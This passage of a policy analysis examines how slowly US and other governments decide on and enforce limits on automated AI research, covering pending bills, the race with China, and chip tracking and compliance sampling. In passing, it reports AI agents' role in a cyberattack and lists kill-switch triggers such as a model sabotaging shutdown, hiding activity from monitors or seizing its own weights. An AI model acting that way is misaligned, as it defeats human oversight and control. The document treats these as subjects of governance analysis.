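| First dates agreed for carrying out the accord | 3 December | 86 |
| New Congress meets | 3 January 2027 | 117 |
| Task force's report due (120 days after the announcement) | 1 February 2027 | 146 |
| Federal law on frontier AI | none by 4 December | more than 87 |

The president took three weeks to reach a voluntary agreement and less than four to set up a task force, while Congress had passed no law governing frontier models after three months. Three months isn't long for a legislature, but it is only a minimum, because the delay hasn't ended. Even the task force's report would arrive almost five months after the warning. If the 17-month path to a tenfold pace had started on the day Coxon quit, more than a quarter of it would have passed before the government received the task force's advice.

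California and New York have moved faster and already have frontier AI laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) thinks how California carries out its law, SB 53, will matter for other governments too. But even California took nearly 20 months to get from first bill to signature, with one party holding both the governorship and the legislature. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September before signing SB 53 a year later.

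### What Congress disagrees about

Congress doesn't lack proposals.

| Bill | Main idea | Where it stood in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (July, since revised) | Reporting and outside audits | Its Republican co-author had not joined the revised version |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | In committees of both chambers |
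| MONITOR Act (December) | Approval before a model's release | Newly introduced by a Democratic senator |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | Government testing, and limits on the pace of progress | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The disagreement is partly about what AI policy is for. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to constrain technology companies and the pace of AI, or pragmatists from both parties could unite to speed up AI adoption. More evidence that AI progress is accelerating might please the second coalition.

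Lawmakers who want restrictions also disagree with each other. In December they still hadn't settled whether a federal law should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while others would accept mandatory incident reporting. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so several committees claim part of the subject, and they rarely act together.

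The election removed one obstacle, since Johnson will no longer control what the House votes on. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. A law that slows down AI companies therefore depends on Trump changing his mind or on a large part of his party voting to override him.

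This could happen quickly. AP quotes Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, predicting that Republican opposition to regulation will "break dramatically" once it starts to break. He has an interest in saying so, but in a September poll 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and a few Republicans have already backed bills.

The US government can also decide quickly when the decision goes against China. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that a suspected Chinese spy had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and a week later it blacklisted seven companies. Lau and colleagues add that Johnson supported putting chip restrictions into the annual defence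 bill. The department may have been preparing the rule before the scandal. Still, the department did not need a new law, because Congress had given it power over exports years earlier, and nobody could object that the rule would help China.

### Is Europe any faster?

A binding law can take years even when most of the governments involved want one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's member states gave their final approval 37 months later, in May 2024. If a government started from nothing on the day full automation arrived and took that long to decide, the decision would take longer than every estimate of the response window calculated from Chan and colleagues' formula.

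But the EU reacted faster to one surprise, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The original proposal barely covered general-purpose models. Because the bill was still under negotiation, legislators could add rules for such models, and they reached a political agreement in December 2023. Shortly before the agreement, France, Germany and Italy had pushed back because they feared that binding rules would hold back European AI companies. Their worry resembled Johnson's, though the competitors they feared included American companies.

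A bill that is already moving through the legislature can therefore save a lot of time. The drafts in Washington may save time too, even if none passes in its current form.

### The race argument

A politician could share Johnson's objection without denying the danger. They could accept that AI progress has doubled in speed and that this is frightening, and oppose slowing down for that reason.

Proponents of the race argument claim that whoever has the most capable AI gains a large military and economic advantage. They argue that China is close enough to take the lead if American companies slow down, and that it will not slow down just because they do. They conclude that somebody will build the dangerous systems anyway, so the United States would give up its lead by holding back, without making the world safer.

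Johnson warned that rushed regulation would lose the race and that losing would be "a threat to every single American". Clayton told CNBC on 30 September that backing away while other countries develop the technology would not be a sound strategy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He later told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high."

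A small calculation shows what has to be true for this to work. Take these made-up chances of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries:

| | China keeps racing | China slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps racing** | 20% | 18% |
| **US slows down** | 18% | 8% |

In this example, the catastrophe is a loss of 100 to the United States, and the advantage it gives up by slowing down is a loss of 5. An American slowdown cuts the expected loss from catastrophe by 2 if China keeps racing and by 10 if China slows down. Since the United States loses 5 by slowing down in either case, Johnson is right to refuse if China keeps racing, but the United States should slow down if China does.

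American leaders don't know what China will do. If c is the chance that China slows down, the United States gains from slowing down when

10c + 2(1 − c) > 5

which means that c has to be above 3/8, or 37.5%. A government that rightly refuses to slow down alone could then accept a mutual limit without changing its mind about anything except China.

With other numbers, the best choice for the United States doesn't depend on whether it trusts China to slow down. If the loss from giving up the advantage is 12, the United States should keep racing even if China is certain to slow down. If the loss is only 1, it should slow down even if China doesn't. People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore still disagree about how bad it would be to come second, how much one country's restraint lowers the risk, and how likely the other country is to follow. Measuring the pace of AI research would not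 settle these disagreements.

### Replies to the race argument

One reply is that China has its own reasons to keep AI under human control. Losing control of an AI system would be as bad for the Chinese government as for the American one, and few governments care more about control than China's. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is some evidence of a shared interest, though a leader who hoped that only the Americans would slow down might say the same thing.

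Another reply is that both sides could accept limits and check each other. This would raise c in the calculation, because each government would know that it could catch the other cheating, and it would also make cheating less attractive. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks governments to invest in technology that could verify a US–China agreement through the chips themselves. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), which summarises IFP's report, also calls for faster work on verification for countries that distrust each other. Governments could not rely on these tools until they were ready, so the reply is a better reason to start work now than to expect a deal this year.

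A third possibility is to give up part of the lead in exchange for more caution. Trump told company executives in September that the United States has "a very big lead". If so, American companies could slow down for a while without falling behind. Fist and colleagues recommend extending the lead over China partly to allow more time for managing risks. But a lead only allows more time if somebody is willing to let it shrink, and Trump immediately added that the United States would keep its lead. A government that always wants a bigger lead first will never slow down. A government that is willing to slow down also needs a good estimate of how far behind its rival is, because a lead that looks like a year may be much shorter.

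Many of the proposed measures, such as reporting how fast research is going, giving evaluators access and preparing emergency powers, wouldn't slow American companies much, so they would hardly help China. The argument also doesn't apply to races between American companies, and a law could slow all of those companies equally. Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slower pace, but no company could slow down without worrying about the others.

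Congress hasn't passed these less burdensome measures either. This suggests that the race with China explains only part of the delay, and that a convincing answer to Johnson wouldn't settle the arguments about state laws, committees and the scope of any limits.

### What the talks with China have produced

In late September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for the two sides to report serious incidents to each other.

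The most concrete result so far is an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described it to CNBC after the meeting, but it did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding limits how fast companies may automate AI research or includes a way to check compliance.

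Trump also said during the trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could still agree to a bilateral deal, since he seems to object mostly to international bodies and to rules that hold back American companies. But in eight weeks of diplomacy, the two governments moved only from a promise to talk to an unwritten understanding about soldiers.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company discovered that its models had broken into Chinese systems, for example, a quick call might keep Chinese leaders from mistaking the break-in for an attack. The channel might also give Chinese officials early evidence that American research was speeding up, which could frighten them into racing harder or make them more interested in a limit.

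### What earlier warnings suggest

Richard Betts, the political scientist who blamed leaders' disbelief for many successful surprise attacks, also wrote in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that leaders who take a warning seriously may still put off a full response. Mobilising an army is expensive and can provoke the war it is meant to prevent, and after several false alarms, the next warning looks like another.

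Israel went through most of this in 1973. It mobilised at great expense in the spring, when an Egyptian attack seemed possible, and no attack came. In the autumn, Israeli intelligence explained away similar signs until the last hours before the war. On the morning of 6 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir accepted that war would start that day. She approved a large mobilisation within hours but refused to strike first, because she feared Israel would look like the aggressor and lose American support.

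In this case, recognition took weeks and the decision took a morning, which counts against the idea that the decision is always the bottleneck. But Meir had the authority to mobilise the army, and the army already had plans for it. A president who wanted to limit automated research would need a law or an emergency power that clearly covers it, and there is no routine plan for doing so. Political risk also shaped what Meir decided, even when it no longer delayed her. A government worried about China may likewise act in time but choose a measure that is too weak.

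The US Congress can act quickly after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In 2008, it approved a 700-billion-dollar rescue of the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The House had rejected the first version four days earlier, but approved a later one after share prices crashed. In both cases the damage was already visible. An acceleration in AI research might cause no visible damage until it is nearly over, so these precedents are reassuring only if a smaller disaster comes first.

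### What happens in war games

Since no government has faced the full situation, researchers have asked people to act it out. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants played senior US national security officials in a crisis involving cyberattacks that nobody could immediately explain. They wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response, because a hostile state, a terrorist group and an AI system out of control require very different measures. In a real crisis, time spent tracing the attack might therefore look like political hesitation.

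Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams run governments and AI companies over several simulated years, has a longer record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between the teams often made the situation more dangerous. Players did reach international agreements, but these were often fragile, and an unexpected crisis could change everybody's plans. This suggests the race argument is powerful but not decisive, since players with strong reasons to race sometimes agreed to stop. However, the findings come largely from what the people running the games noticed, and many players were already interested in AI risk.

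Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises while developing *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of an intelligence explosion. At its turning point, a committee of company and government officials learns that the company's best model may be working against them, while a Chinese competitor is close behind. The committee keeps going in one ending and slows down in the other. The scenario vividly illustrates a decision made under pressure from the race argument after a fairly clear warning, but it isn't evidence of how likely either ending is, because the writers chose both.

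War games are also bad at measuring delay. Players must decide before the round ends, while a real government can always put off a decision by holding another hearing. Players also don't have to win over 31 Republicans, face voters or wait for a recess to finish. The games can show what people might choose when they have to decide.

### Delay and deliberation

Some of the time spent on a decision is useful, as the AI Kill Switch Act shows. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. If Congress had passed the bill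 in a week, the law would have appeared to deal with the attack but probably wouldn't have covered it.

The FRONTIER Act has changed too. It grew out of a bipartisan draft, described in FedScoop's June article *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, that would have stopped states from making their own rules for developing frontier models. By November, Representative Lori Trahan was planning to override only the weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. After five months of argument, the bill deals more directly with automated research, but it has lost the support of Trahan's Republican co-author, at least for now.

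A delay may be worthwhile if lawmakers use it to correct a definition, collect evidence or find out who would bear the costs. They do none of this during a six-week recess or while committee chairs fight over who gets to write the bill. Earlier working groups and committees in Congress produced road maps but no laws on AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Writing a road map can be part of deliberation, but probably not when two have already been written.

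Some hesitation also reflects honest disagreement. Solender quotes a senior Democrat who thinks Coxon is wrong, and says that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them. Fist and colleagues, who take automated research seriously, aren't certain that slowing it down would do more good than harm. In a democracy, people who lose the argument about the pace of AI haven't necessarily caused a delay, and not every month without a restriction is a failure of government.

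Aroneanu suggests that a pause in AI development would give Congress enough time to write good laws. It would, but Congress or the president would first have to agree to the pause, which is harder than agreeing on most of the laws.

### A select committee

Some remedies would speed up the legislature itself. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues for a joint committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026). It considers the threat from automated AI research significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A single committee could hear classified evidence once, build its own expert staff and write one bill instead of five.

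Politicians disagree about creating a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senators John Hickenlooper and Chris Van Hollen support one, while Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Van Hollen then lost the Democratic leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports the proposal. Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. The proposal could therefore start a new dispute over jurisdiction before it resolves the existing ones.

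The committee's effect would depend on its powers. Many select committees can investigate and recommend but can't send a bill to the floor. In 2011, Congress gave a joint committee on the federal deficit much more power. If its 12 members agreed on a plan, both chambers had to vote on it without amendments by a fixed date. The members didn't agree, so Congress had no plan to vote on. A fast procedure can save the months a bill spends waiting for a hearing, but it won't make people agree about China or remove the president's veto.

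As a way to shorten the decision lag, a joint committee therefore seems worth having mainly if Congress creates it before an emergency and guarantees a vote on its bill. Otherwise, it may become another working group.

### Deciding before the emergency

Alternatively, the legislature can decide early and let an official act on that decision later. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the law passes, although most of its other measures would take much longer, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, which makes it the first of the bills to deal directly with automated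 research.

The November chip rule suggests how much time such powers can save. Congress had already debated export controls, so the Commerce Department could act within weeks. A similar power over AI research could cut the decision lag in an emergency from years to days, because one official could sign an order without waiting for Congress to pass a bill.

But that official also has to want to sign it. The commerce secretary works for the president, and this president opposes anything that would "stifle" AI. Bessent has called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and wants the companies to police themselves. Under an administration like this one, a delegated power might go unused for as long as Congress would have spent debating. Delegation helps most when the executive wants to act and the legislature is slow.

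Congress could reduce this dependence with a pre-agreed trigger, which would require the official to act once a measurable condition was met, such as an independent finding that a developer's research had reached a certain speed. Lawmakers could then settle the argument about China in advance, for instance by making the strictest limits depend on similar limits there. But the trigger would bring back the measurement problem. Even after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had not settled whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, and a developer facing an automatic limit would have a strong reason to argue that its speedup was just below the threshold.

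Power granted in advance is also easier to misuse. An order that expires after 60 or 90 days unless Congress renews it would limit the damage from misuse. It would also force lawmakers to deliberate under a deadline while the disputed research is on hold.

All of these laws still have to get through the same Congress and past the same president. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends and says it "can be done in a lame duck session". If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in January.

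## Implementation lag: legal powers, staff and the means to check compliance

Suppose an official orders a frontier developer to stop the automated research on its next model, or to run it at half speed. The company's lawyers ask which law allows the order. Its engineers ask whether the order covers rented data centres and what counts as automated research, since the same models also write code for customers. A week later the company reports that it has complied, and someone in government has to check whether that's true.

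The government therefore needs a legal power that survives a court challenge, staff who understand AI research, a record of where the company's chips are, and a way to check what those chips are doing. If any of these is missing when the official signs, the government has to put it in place while the research continues.

### From adoption to force

Recent rules on frontier AI have taken between three months and more than two years to become enforceable after adoption. The EU's member states approved the AI Act in May 2024, but the European Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent companies its first requests for information that month. American states have mostly moved faster, according to the dates in Tam, in *United States*.

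| Measure | Adopted | What starts, and when | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, January 2026 | about 3 months |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | External auditors, 31 December 2026 | 93 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Duties similar to California's, 1 January 2027 | about 12 months |
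| Illinois's SB 315 | by November 2026 | Yearly independent audits, 2028 | at least 13 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | May 2024 | Enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | 26 months |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so California could start without a large inspectorate. Rules that require audits also need people to carry them out, and the Commission needed an office that could judge companies' answers. But New York's act has much the same content as California's and takes about four times as long to take effect, so some of this lag is due only to the start date legislators chose.

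Most of the accord's 93 days passed before anyone had set a deadline, although it looks almost as fast as SB 53. According to Reuters, the White House and the companies agreed the dates at a meeting on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. The companies then had four weeks to form an internal team and hire an external auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

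An auditor who starts on 31 December still has to learn how the company works. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law. The accord's implementation lag therefore has no end date if the lag ends only when somebody enforces a measure.

### Powers to stop research and powers to slow it

Three of the bills before Congress would create much stronger powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a testing regime for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the testing and how far they reach into a company's own research.

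| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use | Approval before release | Audits and assessments, with no binding federal safety standards |
| Emergency power | Halting orders from the commerce secretary | Power to block dangerous models | Orders to suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
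| Automated research | Limits on its pace, and required human oversight | No direct limit | Disclosure and audits, in the revised version |

(Senator Mark Warner has also used the name "SAFE AI Act" for a different proposal, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions.)

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let CAISI make a developer set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what goes into developing a model, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors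 promise civil penalties and due process, and states could adopt stricter rules.

Most of the act's measures, probably including the limits on pace, would take effect only after 18 months, though halting orders would be available almost immediately. If the law passed on the day AI research became fully automated, the later measures would start a month after the end of the 17-month path to a tenfold pace. Until then, the commerce secretary could halt a model but not slow a company's research, and there would be no evaluators inside the company to advise on when a halt was necessary.

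Even then, limits on the pace of AI progress would be hard to apply. To enforce a cap on the growth of capabilities, CAISI would have to measure that growth, which METR could do only roughly at Anthropic. A cap on inputs, such as the computing power a developer may use for automated research, is easier to check. But each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so CAISI would have to halve the cap to keep their number from growing.

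The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, explicitly covers internal use. Companies that disobey would face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But to use the power, the secretary would first have to find that the company's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A developer whose research has doubled in speed could reply, quite possibly correctly, that no catastrophe is imminent.

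The AI Kill Switch Act has more specific triggers. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several, including a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its activity from monitors or gets unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage also counts. These conditions are easier to defend in court than a general finding of danger, but obedient models that do research ten times as fast as people would meet none of them. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules under the Act within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast, so this power could be ready much sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act.

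Courts could add to the delay. In the United States, a judge can suspend an agency's order while the case continues, and two recent Supreme Court rulings have made it riskier for agencies to rely on a broad reading of an old law. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and *Loper Bright* (2024) stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A general order to slow the most valuable research in the country would be an obvious candidate for challenge under both. A new law that names automated research would remove much of this risk, though a company could still argue that the agency got the facts wrong.

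### Fast action under an old law

The US government already reviews some models before their release. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. By the end of July, the White House had reportedly sent the companies draft standards but hadn't published them.

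On paper, a developer can decline the review. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration does now. Developers don't treat the review as entirely optional, perhaps because of what happened to Anthropic in June.

The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors say the reason was the models' advanced cyber capabilities (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*). Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. The administration lifted the controls around the end of June, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff.

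The US government restricted a leading company's newest models and lifted the restriction in less than three weeks, without a new law. Export controls suit this kind of action because they can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as to customers abroad, which makes it hard to keep a public service running for everyone else. Congress also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual rules on public notice and court review.

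The suspension lasted 18 days, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly officials prepared it. The suspension also affected finished models with paying customers, who would notice at once if Anthropic kept selling access. An order to stop automated research would apply to a model that may have no users outside the company to notice a violation. Still, the episode is strong evidence that implementation doesn't always take a year or more. It can take days when the government already has the legal power, few companies are involved and outsiders can see whether they comply.

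### When the company wants to stop

A developer can stop its own research without a statute or an inspector, because it controls the machines and its engineers know which jobs are running on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in August and September 2026, though no law required it. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

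Stopping is therefore technically quick. Most of the implementation lag comes from forcing unwilling companies to stop and checking whether companies that claim to have stopped have done so. If developers cooperate, a government could avoid much of this lag, at least for a while.

But a company that pauses voluntarily chooses what to pause and when to start again. OpenAI, for instance, had resumed its cybersecurity tests only days before the attack on Hugging Face. Delaying a training run may not slow automated research much, because existing models can keep running experiments and looking for better algorithms. They might even use the six weeks to improve the plan for the run.

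Competition makes long voluntary pauses less likely. In the 17-month calculation, the fifth doubling takes about six weeks, so a company that paused alone for six weeks at that stage could fall a whole doubling behind a rival that carried on. A company might therefore comply faster with an order that covers every American developer than with one that covers it alone.

Amodei wants some of this in law. His outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a powerful new model to build its successor. This would be easier to enforce than a speed limit, since an inspector would need to know only when training ended and when the model started doing research. But the developer could still use its older models, and could dispute whether a slightly improved version counts as new. Some AI safety experts say Amodei's proposals wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

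### Staff who understand the systems

Most of the proposed powers would depend on CAISI or on private organisations that the government approves. CAISI is small. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress advanced in January 2026 allowed it up to $10 million for the fiscal year. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year. FedScoop reported in June that the draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would authorise $100 million.

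Assuming, for illustration, that each specialist costs $300,000 a year including equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and $84 million for 280. Putting ten evaluators inside each of five frontier developers would take 50 people. At its 2026 budget, CAISI couldn't staff that part of the SAFE AI Act even if it did nothing else.

Even with more money, CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff, get them security clearances, and give them time to learn how each company's systems work. These staff would be useful even if AI progress didn't speed up, because somebody has to test new models for cyber and biological risks.

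The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to review models before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so it will have little force until the agency can keep up with every frontier release. The effect of a backlog depends on the law. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model, so an understaffed agency would let models through without reviewing them. If the law instead made developers wait, a staff shortage would delay harmless products and give companies a good reason to lobby for a bigger agency.

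The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would avoid some of the hiring problem by using private testers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that the government should rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But these verifiers would first have to grow and get licences. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster to set up and more independent. Gottheimer adds that outside testers don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews.

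Government testers seem better suited to emergency orders than private auditors. Private auditors can inspect a company's procedures once a year, but deciding whether to halt research may require classified evidence and an answer the same day. Testing will also get harder for both as models improve. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why the models do what they do.

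### Finding the computing power

To enforce an order to stop automated research, a government has to find and control the chips it runs on. The largest data centres are easy to find because they need building permits and enormous amounts of electricity. But developers also rent computing power from cloud companies, some of them abroad, and can spread automated researchers across several sites.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, suggests how difficult it can be to track chips. Megaspeed bought many Nvidia chips and faced allegations that it had helped Chinese companies get restricted ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026. In December, senators were still questioning Nvidia's chief executive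 about his claim to have "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped there. The process took this long even though the investigators already had legal authority over exports and were looking at a single customer.

An American developer would probably be easier to track than a suspected smuggler, because it has contracts with its cloud providers and a government could demand copies. The most useful preparation is therefore a register of which developer uses which chips, updated often enough that officials don't have to compile it during an emergency. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, and IFP wants the government to track chip sales. Officials would then know where to send an inspector, though not what the chips were doing.

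### Checking what the chips are doing

It is fairly easy to check that a data centre has stopped completely, because its power use drops. But hardly anybody wants a developer to turn everything off. Under IFP's version of pacing, developers would move people and computing power from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. The chips would stay on, so inspectors would have to work out what developers were using them for.

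Checking compliance is harder for automated research than for a large training run. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange data, which leaves a recognisable pattern. Automated researchers mostly run finished models that read and write text, which from outside the machine looks much the same as a customer using a coding assistant. A monitoring device designed to catch secret training runs could therefore miss much of the automated research that a government has ordered to stop.

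Inspectors can look at the jobs themselves instead. Suppose the developer keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors pick jobs at random, read what the model was working on and rerun part of each job to check that the log is genuine. If a share f of the jobs is forbidden research, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the jobs are forbidden, inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But OpenAI might be able to run 20 million automated researchers, and 1% of those is 200,000. If the company hides only 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance, and the company would still have 20,000 hidden researchers.

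A few thousand checks aren't many for software, but the method has practical problems. Reading the jobs would expose customers' private data and the developer's secrets. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. The company could also send research through an outside account that looks like a customer's. Random sampling also can't find a job on a chip that isn't in the register.

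Governments can already use ordinary methods to check compliance. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would have officials use audits, operating data, on-site inspections and other forensic reviews. If employees can also safely report cheating, these methods should work reasonably well for a company within the government's own jurisdiction.

Between the United States and China, the ordinary methods are much weaker. Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its companies' computing jobs, so they'd need tools that confirm compliance with a limit without revealing anything else. IFP proposes a consortium of CAISI and industry to build prototypes, along with hardware test sites, prize competitions, research programmes at two government science agencies, and eventually a data centre where outsiders can verify every use. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways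 of monitoring computing power without the other side's help. The need to start with prototypes and prizes suggests that governments don't yet have tools they can rely on.

Any date for finishing this work is a guess, though some parts should come sooner than others. Engineers could attach monitoring devices to existing servers. Security features inside the chips would require a new chip design, and would cover only new chips until the old ones wore out. A rival government would also want to test everything for hidden weaknesses before trusting it. If all this work takes three years, a government that starts on the day of full automation will finish too late in nearly all the scenarios from Chan and colleagues' formula. A domestic order doesn't have to wait for any of it, so missing verification tools are a much stronger reason to expect a late treaty than a late American restriction.

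### The risk of abuse

A power that an official can use within hours is also easy to abuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against cyber intrusions, and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways. He also fears that companies would do just enough to meet the official standard instead of competing to be safer. An administration could also threaten to shut down a company that criticised it.

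The AI Kill Switch Act has several safeguards against misuse. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to limit access or disable one capability. The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government access to its servers, and would keep the model's weights so it could restore the system after a mistake. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year, which protects small developers and universities. IFP's own test for new policies is stricter in one respect, because IFP advises against creating any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

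Most of these safeguards need not slow a response much. Officials can consult each other in an afternoon. A court can review an order after it takes effect, as long as a judge can lift it quickly. The definition of a dangerous incident matters more. A narrow definition protects companies from arbitrary orders but may exclude a rapid acceleration in AI progress that harms no one.

Thierer's objection is strongest against broad shutdown powers and weakest against inspectors, registers and verification research, which don't let officials close anything down. It's also incomplete, because the government would still have power without the new bills. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 using export controls that Congress hadn't written to halt American AI services and that are mostly exempt from ordinary court review. A company worried about abuse might be safer under a law with defined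 triggers, penalties and appeals than under a government that improvises with its existing powers.

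## Effect lag: models already trained and copied

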